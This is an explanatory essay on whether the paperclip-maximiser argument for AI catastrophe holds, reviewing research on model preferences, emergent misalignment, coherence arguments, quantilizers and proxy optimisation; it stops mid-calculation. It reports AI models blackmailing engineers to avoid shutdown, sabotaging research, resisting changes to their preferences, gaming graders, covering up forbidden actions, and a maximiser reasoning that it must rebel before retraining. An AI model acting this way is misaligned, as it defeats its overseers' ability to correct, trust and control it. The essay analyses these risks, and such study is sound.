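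A paperclip maximiser would pass these consistency tests perfectly, so only the content of the models' preferences bears on premise 2. The models had preferences about elections, money, pets, human lives and their own future, a far wider range than any narrow objective would produce. Like people, GPT-4o discounted future money steeply over short delays and more gently over longer ones. Larger models tended to prefer not to gain power by force.

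Some of the preferences were ugly. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much GPT-4o valued N lives from each country by fitting a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The numbers a and b differ by country, and the researchers compared the curves to calculate that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny such preferences if asked directly, and they appear only in the pattern of its answers across many comparisons. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences changed, as Bostrom expected of an agent that judges every option by its current goal.

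These look like distorted human concerns rather than alien ones. The study also found that larger models have more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same human text. The finding extends Pressman's argument that models arrive at similar concepts, since they seem to arrive at similar preferences too.

The preferences are consistent, while the Redwood researcher found a kludge, but the two findings are about different things. Choosing "A" or "B" requires no sacrifice or planning from a model, whereas the Redwood researcher watched models work for hours under pressures much like those of training. A model could choose consistently between "A" and "B" and still behave inconsistently during long tasks.

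### Small lessons with wide effects

If a model's values come mostly from human text, a small amount of further training might change many of them at once. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an AI writes code with security holes for a user and doesn't mention the holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. When the researchers then asked the model a chosen set of open questions on unrelated subjects, about 20% of its answers were seriously misaligned. Its misaligned answers included dangerous advice and the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

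The wider change did not appear in a comparison experiment where the code was just as insecure but the user had requested it for a class on computer security. The change apparently depended on what the examples implied about the AI that wrote the code. A network trained on a great deal of fiction and argument has learned what sort of character secretly sabotages people, and training on the bad code seems to have made it act more like that character.

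This result counts against the idea that training leaves a random goal in an otherwise blank mind. The model moved from "helpful assistant" to "villain", and both are human ideas. The result isn't reassuring, because a few thousand examples were enough to cause the change and nobody had intended it. But any reader would recognise a villain's motive for wanting to enslave humanity, unlike the motive that is supposed to produce the squiggles in Yudkowsky's story.

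The effect can also work in the other direction. In earlier tests, models in fictional office dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it. They concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so a model acting alone with software tools fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about treacherous AIs. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

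They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it gave in when three fictional scenarios tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
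| Similar scenes in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the scenes with reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to *people* facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on the advice conversations was the most surprising success, because they look very unlike the test. In them, the human has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on scenes resembling the test. In separate experiments, training on both stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's *constitution*, its statement of how Claude should behave and why, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

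Anthropic's own researchers don't agree that alignment training usually turns out this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

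The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt also did poorly. Training on 30 million tokens of good behaviour in nearly identical situations removed only a third of the problem. They kept the methods that carried over to other situations and dropped those that didn't. Their work shows that broad improvement is possible, but Lindsey's remark suggests that developers can't count on it.

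Højmark and colleagues point out that training a reward-seeker to behave well might teach it only that graders like good behaviour in the situations it trained on, which could also explain better behaviour on a test. The success with the advice data is some evidence against this, since the model never practised the situations in the test. But a model could still learn from the advice what Anthropic approves of and apply that to a scenario that looks like a test.

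Reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour as well. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model in realistic situations for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to be corrected improved its results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this in *Beneficial Trait RL* with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The trained model was also harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. They got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training examples weren't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

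### More reinforcement learning, and more power

Most of the encouraging findings depend on what models absorb from human writing during their initial training on text, and developers are relying less on that stage. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning on balance now uses more computing than the initial training, and draws on about a million practice environments. One recent model, Beam, trained on text for under four weeks with 6,144 chips, then went through four weeks of reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips.

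The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found are among the results most likely to change. They tested models from early 2025 or before. If shared training text made those preferences similar and recognisably human, long training for reward could make them less so, and the o3 results suggest one direction the change might take. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, training in a million varied environments would strengthen whichever general motive scores best, and something more unified could replace today's loose habits. Whether that was reward-seeking or a sincere wish to help would depend heavily on how often the graders were wrong.

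It is also uncertain how long the effects of good early training last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but they used environments designed to make the model harmless. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic later had AI agents devise remedies for ten alignment failures, but it also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The effect Betley and colleagues found might last longer, since it depends only on the model keeping its general ideas of good and bad characters, but nobody has shown that it would survive such training.

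Researchers may also find it harder to see how models reason. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A future model might have a more coherent goal than o3 did and leave less evidence of it.

None of the models in these studies had the power that the catastrophe scenario assumes. People could switch them off, retrain them or refuse to use them, so a model that cared about its score, its survival or its users had some reason to behave well. Kutasov and colleagues say that models were not yet capable enough for a failure such as blackmail to be catastrophic. The blackmail was fictional, and a model that suspects a scenario is fictional may act differently when the stakes are real. Højmark and colleagues could change what a model believed its grader wanted, but they couldn't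 put it in a world where no grader had power over it.

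## Would the AI pursue its goal without limit?

Someone who likes paperclips might buy a few boxes and stop. According to the third premise, an AI with an arbitrary objective would be a maximiser, so it wouldn't stop. People who expect this rely mainly on the *coherence argument*. A trader can get an agent with inconsistent preferences to waste its resources, so a capable agent should develop consistent preferences. It would then act as if it assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest expected number.

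### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a pear and $30. A trader sells it a banana for the pear and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent, then a pear for the apple and a cent. The AI has its pear back and $29.97. After 1,000 rounds it has a pear and no money.

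Philosophers call this a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson explains that its victims end up paying for what they already had, and that this can happen even if they see every choice coming. An agent that gave each fruit a fixed number and always chose the higher one would be safe, because no three numbers can satisfy

u(apple) > u(banana) > u(pear) > u(apple)

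The 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins by asking why anyone should use expected utility just because academics like it. The money pump suggests a practical reason to use it, since an agent with circular preferences loses things it wants.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends the idea to gambles. An agent's choices fit the pattern of maximising expected utility if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions:

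- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as pears, it likes apples at least as much as pears.
- Independence: if it prefers apples to bananas, it also prefers a 10% chance of an apple to a 10% chance of a banana, when the other 90% is the same in both gambles.
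- Continuity: if it ranks bananas between apples and pears, some gamble between an apple and a pear is better than a banana, and some other gamble is worse.

This theorem doesn't involve money pumps. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI safety researchers often cite the theorem as if it proved that every other kind of agent can be exploited. That conclusion requires a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and those arguments rely on further assumptions.

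The essay focuses on completeness. Imagine a woman who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete. A trader could try to exploit this when she has the egg by offering to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose a dollar.

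But she can protect herself by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. If she knows which trades are coming and can think ahead, this rule never makes her act against her preferences. An agent like her can therefore avoid this kind of money pump without satisfying the theorem's conditions.

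This is a good reply to the claim that a capable agent *must* maximise expected utility. It helps less against the paperclip scenario, because an AI with gaps in its preferences could still always prefer more paperclips to fewer. Gaps would make it safer only if they affected the right choices, such as the choice between staying switched on and being switched off.

### Consistent does not mean insatiable

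Even an agent that met all four conditions might be harmless. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If its utility function assigns 1 to the exact twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else, the creature maximises its utility perfectly and has no reason to use the atoms people are made of.

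The coherence argument therefore supports only half of the definition of a maximiser. It gives a reason to expect an AI to choose the highest-scoring option, but not to expect its score to keep rising with the number of paperclips.

Capping the goal would limit the AI less than it seems to. Suppose an AI wants exactly a million paperclips, has made them, and thinks there is a 99% chance that they will still exist in a year. If taking over the local police would raise that chance to 99.9%, and the AI cares about nothing else, it will do so. It will then look for a way to reach 99.99%, because it can always make the paperclips a little safer. A deadline would limit it more. An AI that cared only about how many paperclips exist tomorrow evening would have no reason to expand to other star systems, because it couldn't reach them in time.

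An AI might also value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, as most people do with money. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be like this, so that a misaligned AI would rather accept a payment than gamble on a rebellion. To see how much difference it could make, let r be the share of the universe's resources that the AI gets, and suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If its utility is simply r, the rebellion is worth 0.5, and humans would have to offer more than half the universe to prevent it. Now suppose that its utility is

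U = r / (r + 0.000000001)

The rebellion is still worth about 0.5 to this AI, but so is a guaranteed billionth of the universe, so the AI would choose peace if it were guaranteed anything more. It always prefers more to less and is as consistent as the other AI. It would still have to trust humans to keep their promise, though a promise of such a small share is easier to believe than a promise of half the universe.

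The coherence argument doesn't make the greedy version more likely than the easily satisfied one. Which one we got would depend on training.

### Pressure to become more consistent

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, accepts that consistency doesn't logically rule out any behaviour. But she argues that it can make some behaviour more likely, and that an agent may be in conflict with itself even if an outsider could explain its actions.

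In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $1 more than at the start, still without morning classes. An observer could say that the program just enjoys agreeing with gym salespeople. But if it really wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently in each decision, it has a reason to change how it decides.

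The change could happen because the program corrects itself, its makers correct it, or less wasteful rivals replace it. Grace expects the corrected version to resemble the original. An agent that used to value a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start valuing something unrelated. It will also waste less effort undoing its own work, so it will change the world more in whatever direction it favours.

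Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. It hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. It might act faster on AIs, because developers can retrain them in weeks and have a commercial reason to remove waste.

Self-correction can also fail. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows this with another circle of fruit. An agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, so a trader can still take all its money.

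If the pressure is real, it makes premise 3 somewhat more likely, but only for an AI whose goal was already open-ended. The gym program has a limited goal, so once corrected, it would buy the right membership and stop.

### From thermostats to maximisers

Grace places goal-directed machines on a spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows, and much further along, a system that upgrades your house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68°F. No physical system can reach the far end, because working out the best possible action takes too much computing. Humans are somewhere between the two ends.

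She thinks many useful systems could be much less goal-directed than humans. A housekeeping robot might run on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house but never look for a strange new way to keep it tidy, or rebuild itself to care more about tidiness. Similarly, an AI could make the plans and forecasts that someone trying to make Walmart profitable would make, without considering whether to control everyone's brains.

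Businesses have reason to want systems that are more goal-directed than this, since such systems can work out what to do without a person directing them. But if systems that pursue their instructions too literally cause trouble, businesses also have reason not to make them as goal-directed as possible. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

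In 2022 she could imagine an economy where most demand was for programs like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Companies now sell models that work for hours towards a result, so demand has shifted towards more goal-directed systems. It is still uncertain how far this shift will go and how goal-directed a system has to be before it becomes dangerous.

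Some critics argue that training would weed out maximisers. An AI might expect to make a billion paperclips if it behaves, and 10³⁰ if it takes over the world. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, an attempt would yield 10²¹ paperclips on average, so a maximiser with no better option should try. It would almost certainly fail, and its developers would delete it. An AI that was content to do its job would survive and receive more computing power.

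The critics reply that a maximiser with a fixed goal often can't wait until its chances are better, even if it is clever enough to see the advantage of waiting. If its developers plan to retrain it next week to make staples, it must act now or lose its current goal. An AI less strongly committed to its goal would let the retraining go ahead.

This argument assumes that AIs will spend a long time able to do noticeable harm but unable to win, and that people will punish the harm they notice. But an army might train an AI on larger and larger wars, and a company might keep a ruthless AI because it was profitable. Selection would then favour the behaviour it is supposed to remove. Even careful developers can delete only the maximisers that reveal themselves, so the argument works best if retraining is frequent enough to make them do so.

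### Keeping many things within limits

Living things are a different model for having a goal. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, builds on the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued in 1972 that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, not maximizing one of them. An animal needs enough water, warmth and food, but too much of any of them can kill it.

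In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says that evolution gave animals many "vicarious selectors", internal checks that reject a bad action before natural selection can weed out the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The checks respond to different dangers and often conflict, so one can restrain another. If a twig cracks nearby, fear can interrupt whatever the animal was doing. He thinks intelligent AIs will need a similar mixture of checks, and that language models have already absorbed one from human writing.

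He also argues that a single-minded maximiser couldn't work, because it would have too many possibilities to evaluate. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a game of chess can go in

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has no fixed list of moves at all. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and the remedies would interfere with each other. If it replaced wood with metal because of the termites, it would have more rust.

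This shows that no AI could find the *best* plan for making paperclips, but the third premise doesn't require it to. A maximiser only has to choose the highest-scoring action among those it has considered. Chess programs beat every grandmaster while considering a tiny fraction of possible games. An AI could likewise use what it learned from human writing to decide which plans to consider, then choose the one it expected to make the most paperclips. Heylighen is right that intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant, but that sense can be as useful for pursuing one goal as for pursuing many.

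His account of living things is better evidence that a highly capable mind *can* have many competing goals, since humans do. But competing goals don't guarantee modest ambitions, because humans have all these internal checks and have still taken over much of the planet.

Heylighen makes an exception for AIs that copy themselves and vary, because he shares Hendrycks's worry that selection could give them drives of their own. These AIs might then compete with humans for electricity.

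### Choosing at random from the best plans

Engineers might also build an AI designed not to seek the highest-scoring plan. The obvious design is a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan that is good enough. But one such plan might be to build a maximiser and let it do the work, so a satisficer could create the kind of AI it was meant to replace.

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, who later proposed that goals are "oblique" to intelligence, suggested a design called a *quantilizer*. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a quantilizer starts with a range of actions weighted by likelihood, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top few per cent, and picks one of those at random.

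Suppose a factory manager might propose any of 1,000 plans for making more paperclips, all equally likely. One of them is a disaster that happens to rank highest under the AI's flawed goal.

| Who chooses | Chance of the disastrous plan |
|---|---|
| The manager | 1 in 1,000 |
| A quantilizer using the top 10% (100 plans) | 1 in 100 |
| A quantilizer using the top 1% (10 plans) | 1 in 10 |
| A maximiser | Certain |

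Taylor proved a general version of this. If q is the fraction of actions that the quantilizer keeps, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the original range

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of plans can do at most 10 times as much expected harm as imitating the manager, and one that picks from the top 1% can do at most 100 times as much. If managers would choose a catastrophic plan only once in a billion tries, the top-1% quantilizer would choose one at most once in ten million. It would also rarely hand its work to a maximiser if managers rarely do.

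The guarantee weakens as the AI becomes more useful. For the AI to find a plan so good that only one manager in a billion would think of it, q has to be about a billionth, and the AI could then be a billion times as dangerous as a manager. Small risks also add up over many decisions, and Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The method also depends on choosing the original range well, which is difficult if nobody knows what safe behaviour looks like for a task that no human has done.

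Quantilizers show that an AI can be better than a human at reaching a goal without pursuing it to the limit. But they make premise 3 much less likely only if developers build AIs this way.

### Do language models run away?

Experiments have begun to test whether current models fail by single-mindedly pursuing something or by making a mess. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

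error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. If an archer always misses by 3 cm to the left, the bias is 3, the variance is 0, and the average squared error is 9. All of that error comes from bias, so error-incoherence is 0. If another archer misses by 3 cm to the left half the time and 3 cm to the right the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but it all comes from variance, so error-incoherence is 1. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal should resemble the first archer.

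The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, the longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only because hard questions take longer.

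Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

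Averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size, as statistics predicts. An AI acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't take back an action and try again. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their tasks had known right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, because they worry that this consistent error will come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. OpenAI's o3, which broke or kept its promises depending on what it predicted its grader would want, may be an early example. The paperclip scenario is about this kind of error, so the study is much better evidence about ordinary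 mistakes than about premise 3.

Another experiment found failures that look more like runaway maximising. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, very simple balancing tasks. Each model did every task ten times, with 100 steps each time, and received a score after each step. In one task, it had to keep two randomly drifting quantities near their targets, and too much of either lowered the score.

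The models mostly managed a single quantity well, but with two they often began well and then accumulated too much of one. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to a quantity that was already far above its target, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 over its target.

In another task, models collected two goods. The more they had of either, the less an extra unit was worth, so a balance between the two was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial by collecting both. From step 11 on, it collected only one of them, and it finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance helped a lot, but some trials still went wrong.

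In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say that models rarely recovered after switching to this behaviour. They consider several explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to maximise when in doubt, or training may have added up different rewards in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one of them. The models may also have been imitating their own recent actions.

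The numbers in the most extreme trial fit imitation best. An agent that wanted as much as possible of the second quantity could have asked for a million at once instead of going from 15 to 20 to 25. GPT-4o mini did exactly what a language model would do if it were continuing a series of numbers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these models had an unlimited goal, and stronger evidence that a model can act as if it had one when it doesn't. More capable models might not make this mistake.

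The two experiments could reflect the same behaviour, although one found scattered failures and the other found single-minded ones. GPT-4o mini lost control of the second quantity at different times in different trials, and finished 10,978 over its target in one, 227 over in another and 131 over in a third. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, results that vary this much would be highly incoherent, even though the model spent much of each trial pushing in one direction. Wide variation across trials therefore doesn't rule out a runaway in any one of them.

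## Would a nearly right goal still leave an empty future?

If a maximiser had exactly the right goal, it would be good that it never stopped pursuing it. The fourth premise says that the world that best satisfies an AI's goal would contain almost nothing of value. Few people doubt this when the goal is making paperclips. But the behaviour of current models suggests that training might produce a goal that resembles human values without matching them. The premise then has to cover goals like that too, which makes it a much stronger claim.

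### Nine digits out of ten

Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that unless the goals shaping the future inherit human morality reliably and in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

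Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. Unlike people, it doesn't want new experiences for their own sake. It would work out which experience was best and then replay it forever, everywhere it could reach. The experience might be very good, but nothing else would ever happen.

In a second example, the mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether this third mind was possible.

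He claimed that more than one omission could be fatal, not that every omission would be. He also denied demanding a future full of humans. He would welcome a galaxy of beings who looked nothing like us and had pleasures he couldn't imagine, and he thought success would look like this. But the wish for such a galaxy is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have it, so it would have no reason to create one.

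This is a good argument that a future without human values won't be directed toward what humans value. To conclude that it will contain almost nothing we value, we also need to assume that good things rarely appear as by-products. That seems reasonable for an AI that maximizes paperclips, because any matter used for art or friendship could have become more paperclips. It is less obvious for an AI with a nearly right goal, which would be trying to produce many of the things we want.

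### Complicated values and fragile values

People often confuse the fragility of human values with their complexity. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two in a longer article on GreaterWrong, also called *Complexity of value*. Values are complex if no short description captures them, and fragile if a small error in the description destroys most of the value of the result.

Yudkowsky's case that human values are complex begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky doubts that these reduce to one another. Giving people a little more freedom may make them happier, but a powerful enough AI whose only goal was happiness would have no need for freedom. It could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

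He also imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a perfect simulation. The person then has to explain why friends should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each explanation adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the previous ones.

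To argue that value is fragile, Yudkowsky supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes of computer memory. An AI with 950 of those bytes might produce none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious.

A description's complexity doesn't determine how fragile it is. A phone number is short, but one wrong digit makes it useless. A photograph of a face takes millions of numbers to describe, yet you could change 5% of them at random and still recognise the person. So showing that human values are complex doesn't show that they are fragile.

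Complexity looked like the greater obstacle when people expected programmers to write an AI's goal by hand. Complexity matters less if Pressman is right that language models already have a rich concept of happiness. But Yudkowsky has another argument, which applies to learned values too. He thinks factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer explanations that are simple and fit the evidence. An AI that learns this core on some problems can use it on very different ones. He expects morality to have no such core, so an AI that behaves well in the situations it trained on may behave badly in a new one.

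The model that Kutasov and colleagues trained only on ethical advice is some evidence against this, since it behaved better in situations it had never practised. But the tests used fairly ordinary human situations, so we can learn little from them about how a model would judge possible uses of a galaxy.

### Learning what a face looks like

Grace questioned both claims in her 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile?*. In the usual thought experiments, somebody writes down what is good and forgets an item such as consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A system that learns from pictures of faces rarely makes that kind of mistake. Its faces may be slightly wrong, but most are clearly faces. Grace expects a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples would also make milder errors than those in the thought experiments.

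She adds that even a written description might come close if a hundred people spent a hundred years correcting it. The examples of failure come from writers who spent perhaps an hour imagining what a careless person would leave out.

A commenter replied that any maximiser would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. The comparison with faces helps explain why. Asking a network that has learned about faces for a typical example usually produces a picture that looks fine. But when a network scores how facelike a picture is, adjusting the picture to maximise that score often produces a strange pattern that scores higher than any real photograph. The network learned from ordinary pictures, so its scores for very unusual ones can be badly wrong, and a thorough search finds those errors, as in Pressman's account of deep search.

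Grace used the comparison again in 2022, and critics gave much the same reply. They also pointed out that faces are unusually easy to check, while nobody can tell at a glance whether a plan for the next thousand years is good. An image generator that fails once in a million tries is still useful, but an AI that controls the world might have only one chance.

Grace's objection makes it less likely that a learned goal would lack something as basic as consciousness. The reply shows that a goal can include all the basics and still give absurd results when an AI pursues it to the limit. How much learning protects us therefore depends on the third premise. An AI that aimed for futures *like* the good ones it had learned about would use its knowledge in the first way and avoid much of the danger.

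Grace's other main doubt is about speed. If an AI took over suddenly, errors in its values might become permanent, though she doesn't think it obvious that even this would destroy all value. If AIs gained influence gradually, people could keep correcting their values, and the outcome would depend on whether they did so faster than the AIs gained power. Laws and social pressure already restrain, imperfectly, many powerful actors whose aims differ from most people's, such as corporations. By the time AIs were in charge, she suggests, their values might be good enough to produce a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one possible.

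### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model of what happens when a robot's goal omits some of what people care about. People in the model care about several features of the world, called *attributes*, and want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. People can't describe everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as it can.

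One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' interactions (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). The true value is

U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers can measure A and B much more easily than D, so they tell the system to maximise A + B. Suppose that A and B both start at 1, C and D both start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. U is then 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and interactions, U rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But A + B is only 10 at that point and can still go higher, so the system continues. It stops when A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are both zero. A +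 B and U are then both about 14.1, which leaves U below its starting value of 16.

This happens because, as long as any diversity remained, the system could give up a little of it and use the freed attention to gain revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in general that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level.

They also prove that the true value can eventually fall below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough. The second condition fails in the calculation above because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. The final U there is still 71% of the maximum, so the future is disappointing but far from empty.

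The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), makes a similar criticism. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, neither can be negative, and the limit on resources is

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

An AI that maximises happiness alone will end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 2 units of each, its total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. If it started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Leaving something out of the AI's goal can therefore make the world better or worse, depending on where it started and how low the neglected attribute can go.

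Neth also thinks that the first condition rules out too much. It can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, yet a proxy could clearly do harm in a world with such a limit. His alternative condition is that the world now has some of a good that the proxy leaves out, and that any world with the minimum amount of that good would be worse than ours. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually make the world worse than it is today.

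This condition is easy to accept if the missing good is consciousness. But its conclusion is also weaker than Yudkowsky's, because a world can be worse than ours and still contain a lot of value. Whether one omission can empty the future depends on how the different goods combine. If they add up, as in the example of online posts, losing one costs only what that one contributed. If they multiply, losing one costs everything:

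consciousness × enjoyment × variety = 0 × 10 × 10 = 0

Consciousness plausibly works like this, because a pleasure that nobody feels is worthless. Variety is a harder case, because a world that repeated one wonderful hour would have lost a lot, but the people living through that hour might still enjoy it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to prevent the damage. If the robot can keep every unmentioned attribute at its current level, people can give it a proxy whose score rises only when the world improves. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals with whatever matters most at that point. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

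Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute to do this, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a method that requires less information, in which people let the AI pursue the best proxy they have, turn it off when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. Both methods need an AI that accepts correction. They could help during the gradual change that Grace describes, but would come too late if an AI already more powerful than humanity refused to cooperate.

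### A goal that is right almost everywhere

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies much smaller errors than leaving out diversity or consciousness. In its model, developers train an AI until its value function nearly matches the true human one, and then let it reshape the world. The researchers asked how close the match must be to rule out a *catastrophic* proxy, one that leads any sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible result.

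In their example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. It can send each of two trains straight ahead or make it turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| What the trains do | True value | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The AI is right about three of the four results. What it does depends on how strongly it optimises. Cross and colleagues use several kinds of optimiser, including a *Boltzmann optimiser*, which makes a result more likely the higher the AI values it:

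P(x) = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) / Σ p(y) × e^(k × g(y))

Here p(x) is the probability of result x before the AI acts, g(x) is its value to the AI, and k is the AI's optimising power. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all four results start out equally likely, the formula gives these figures:

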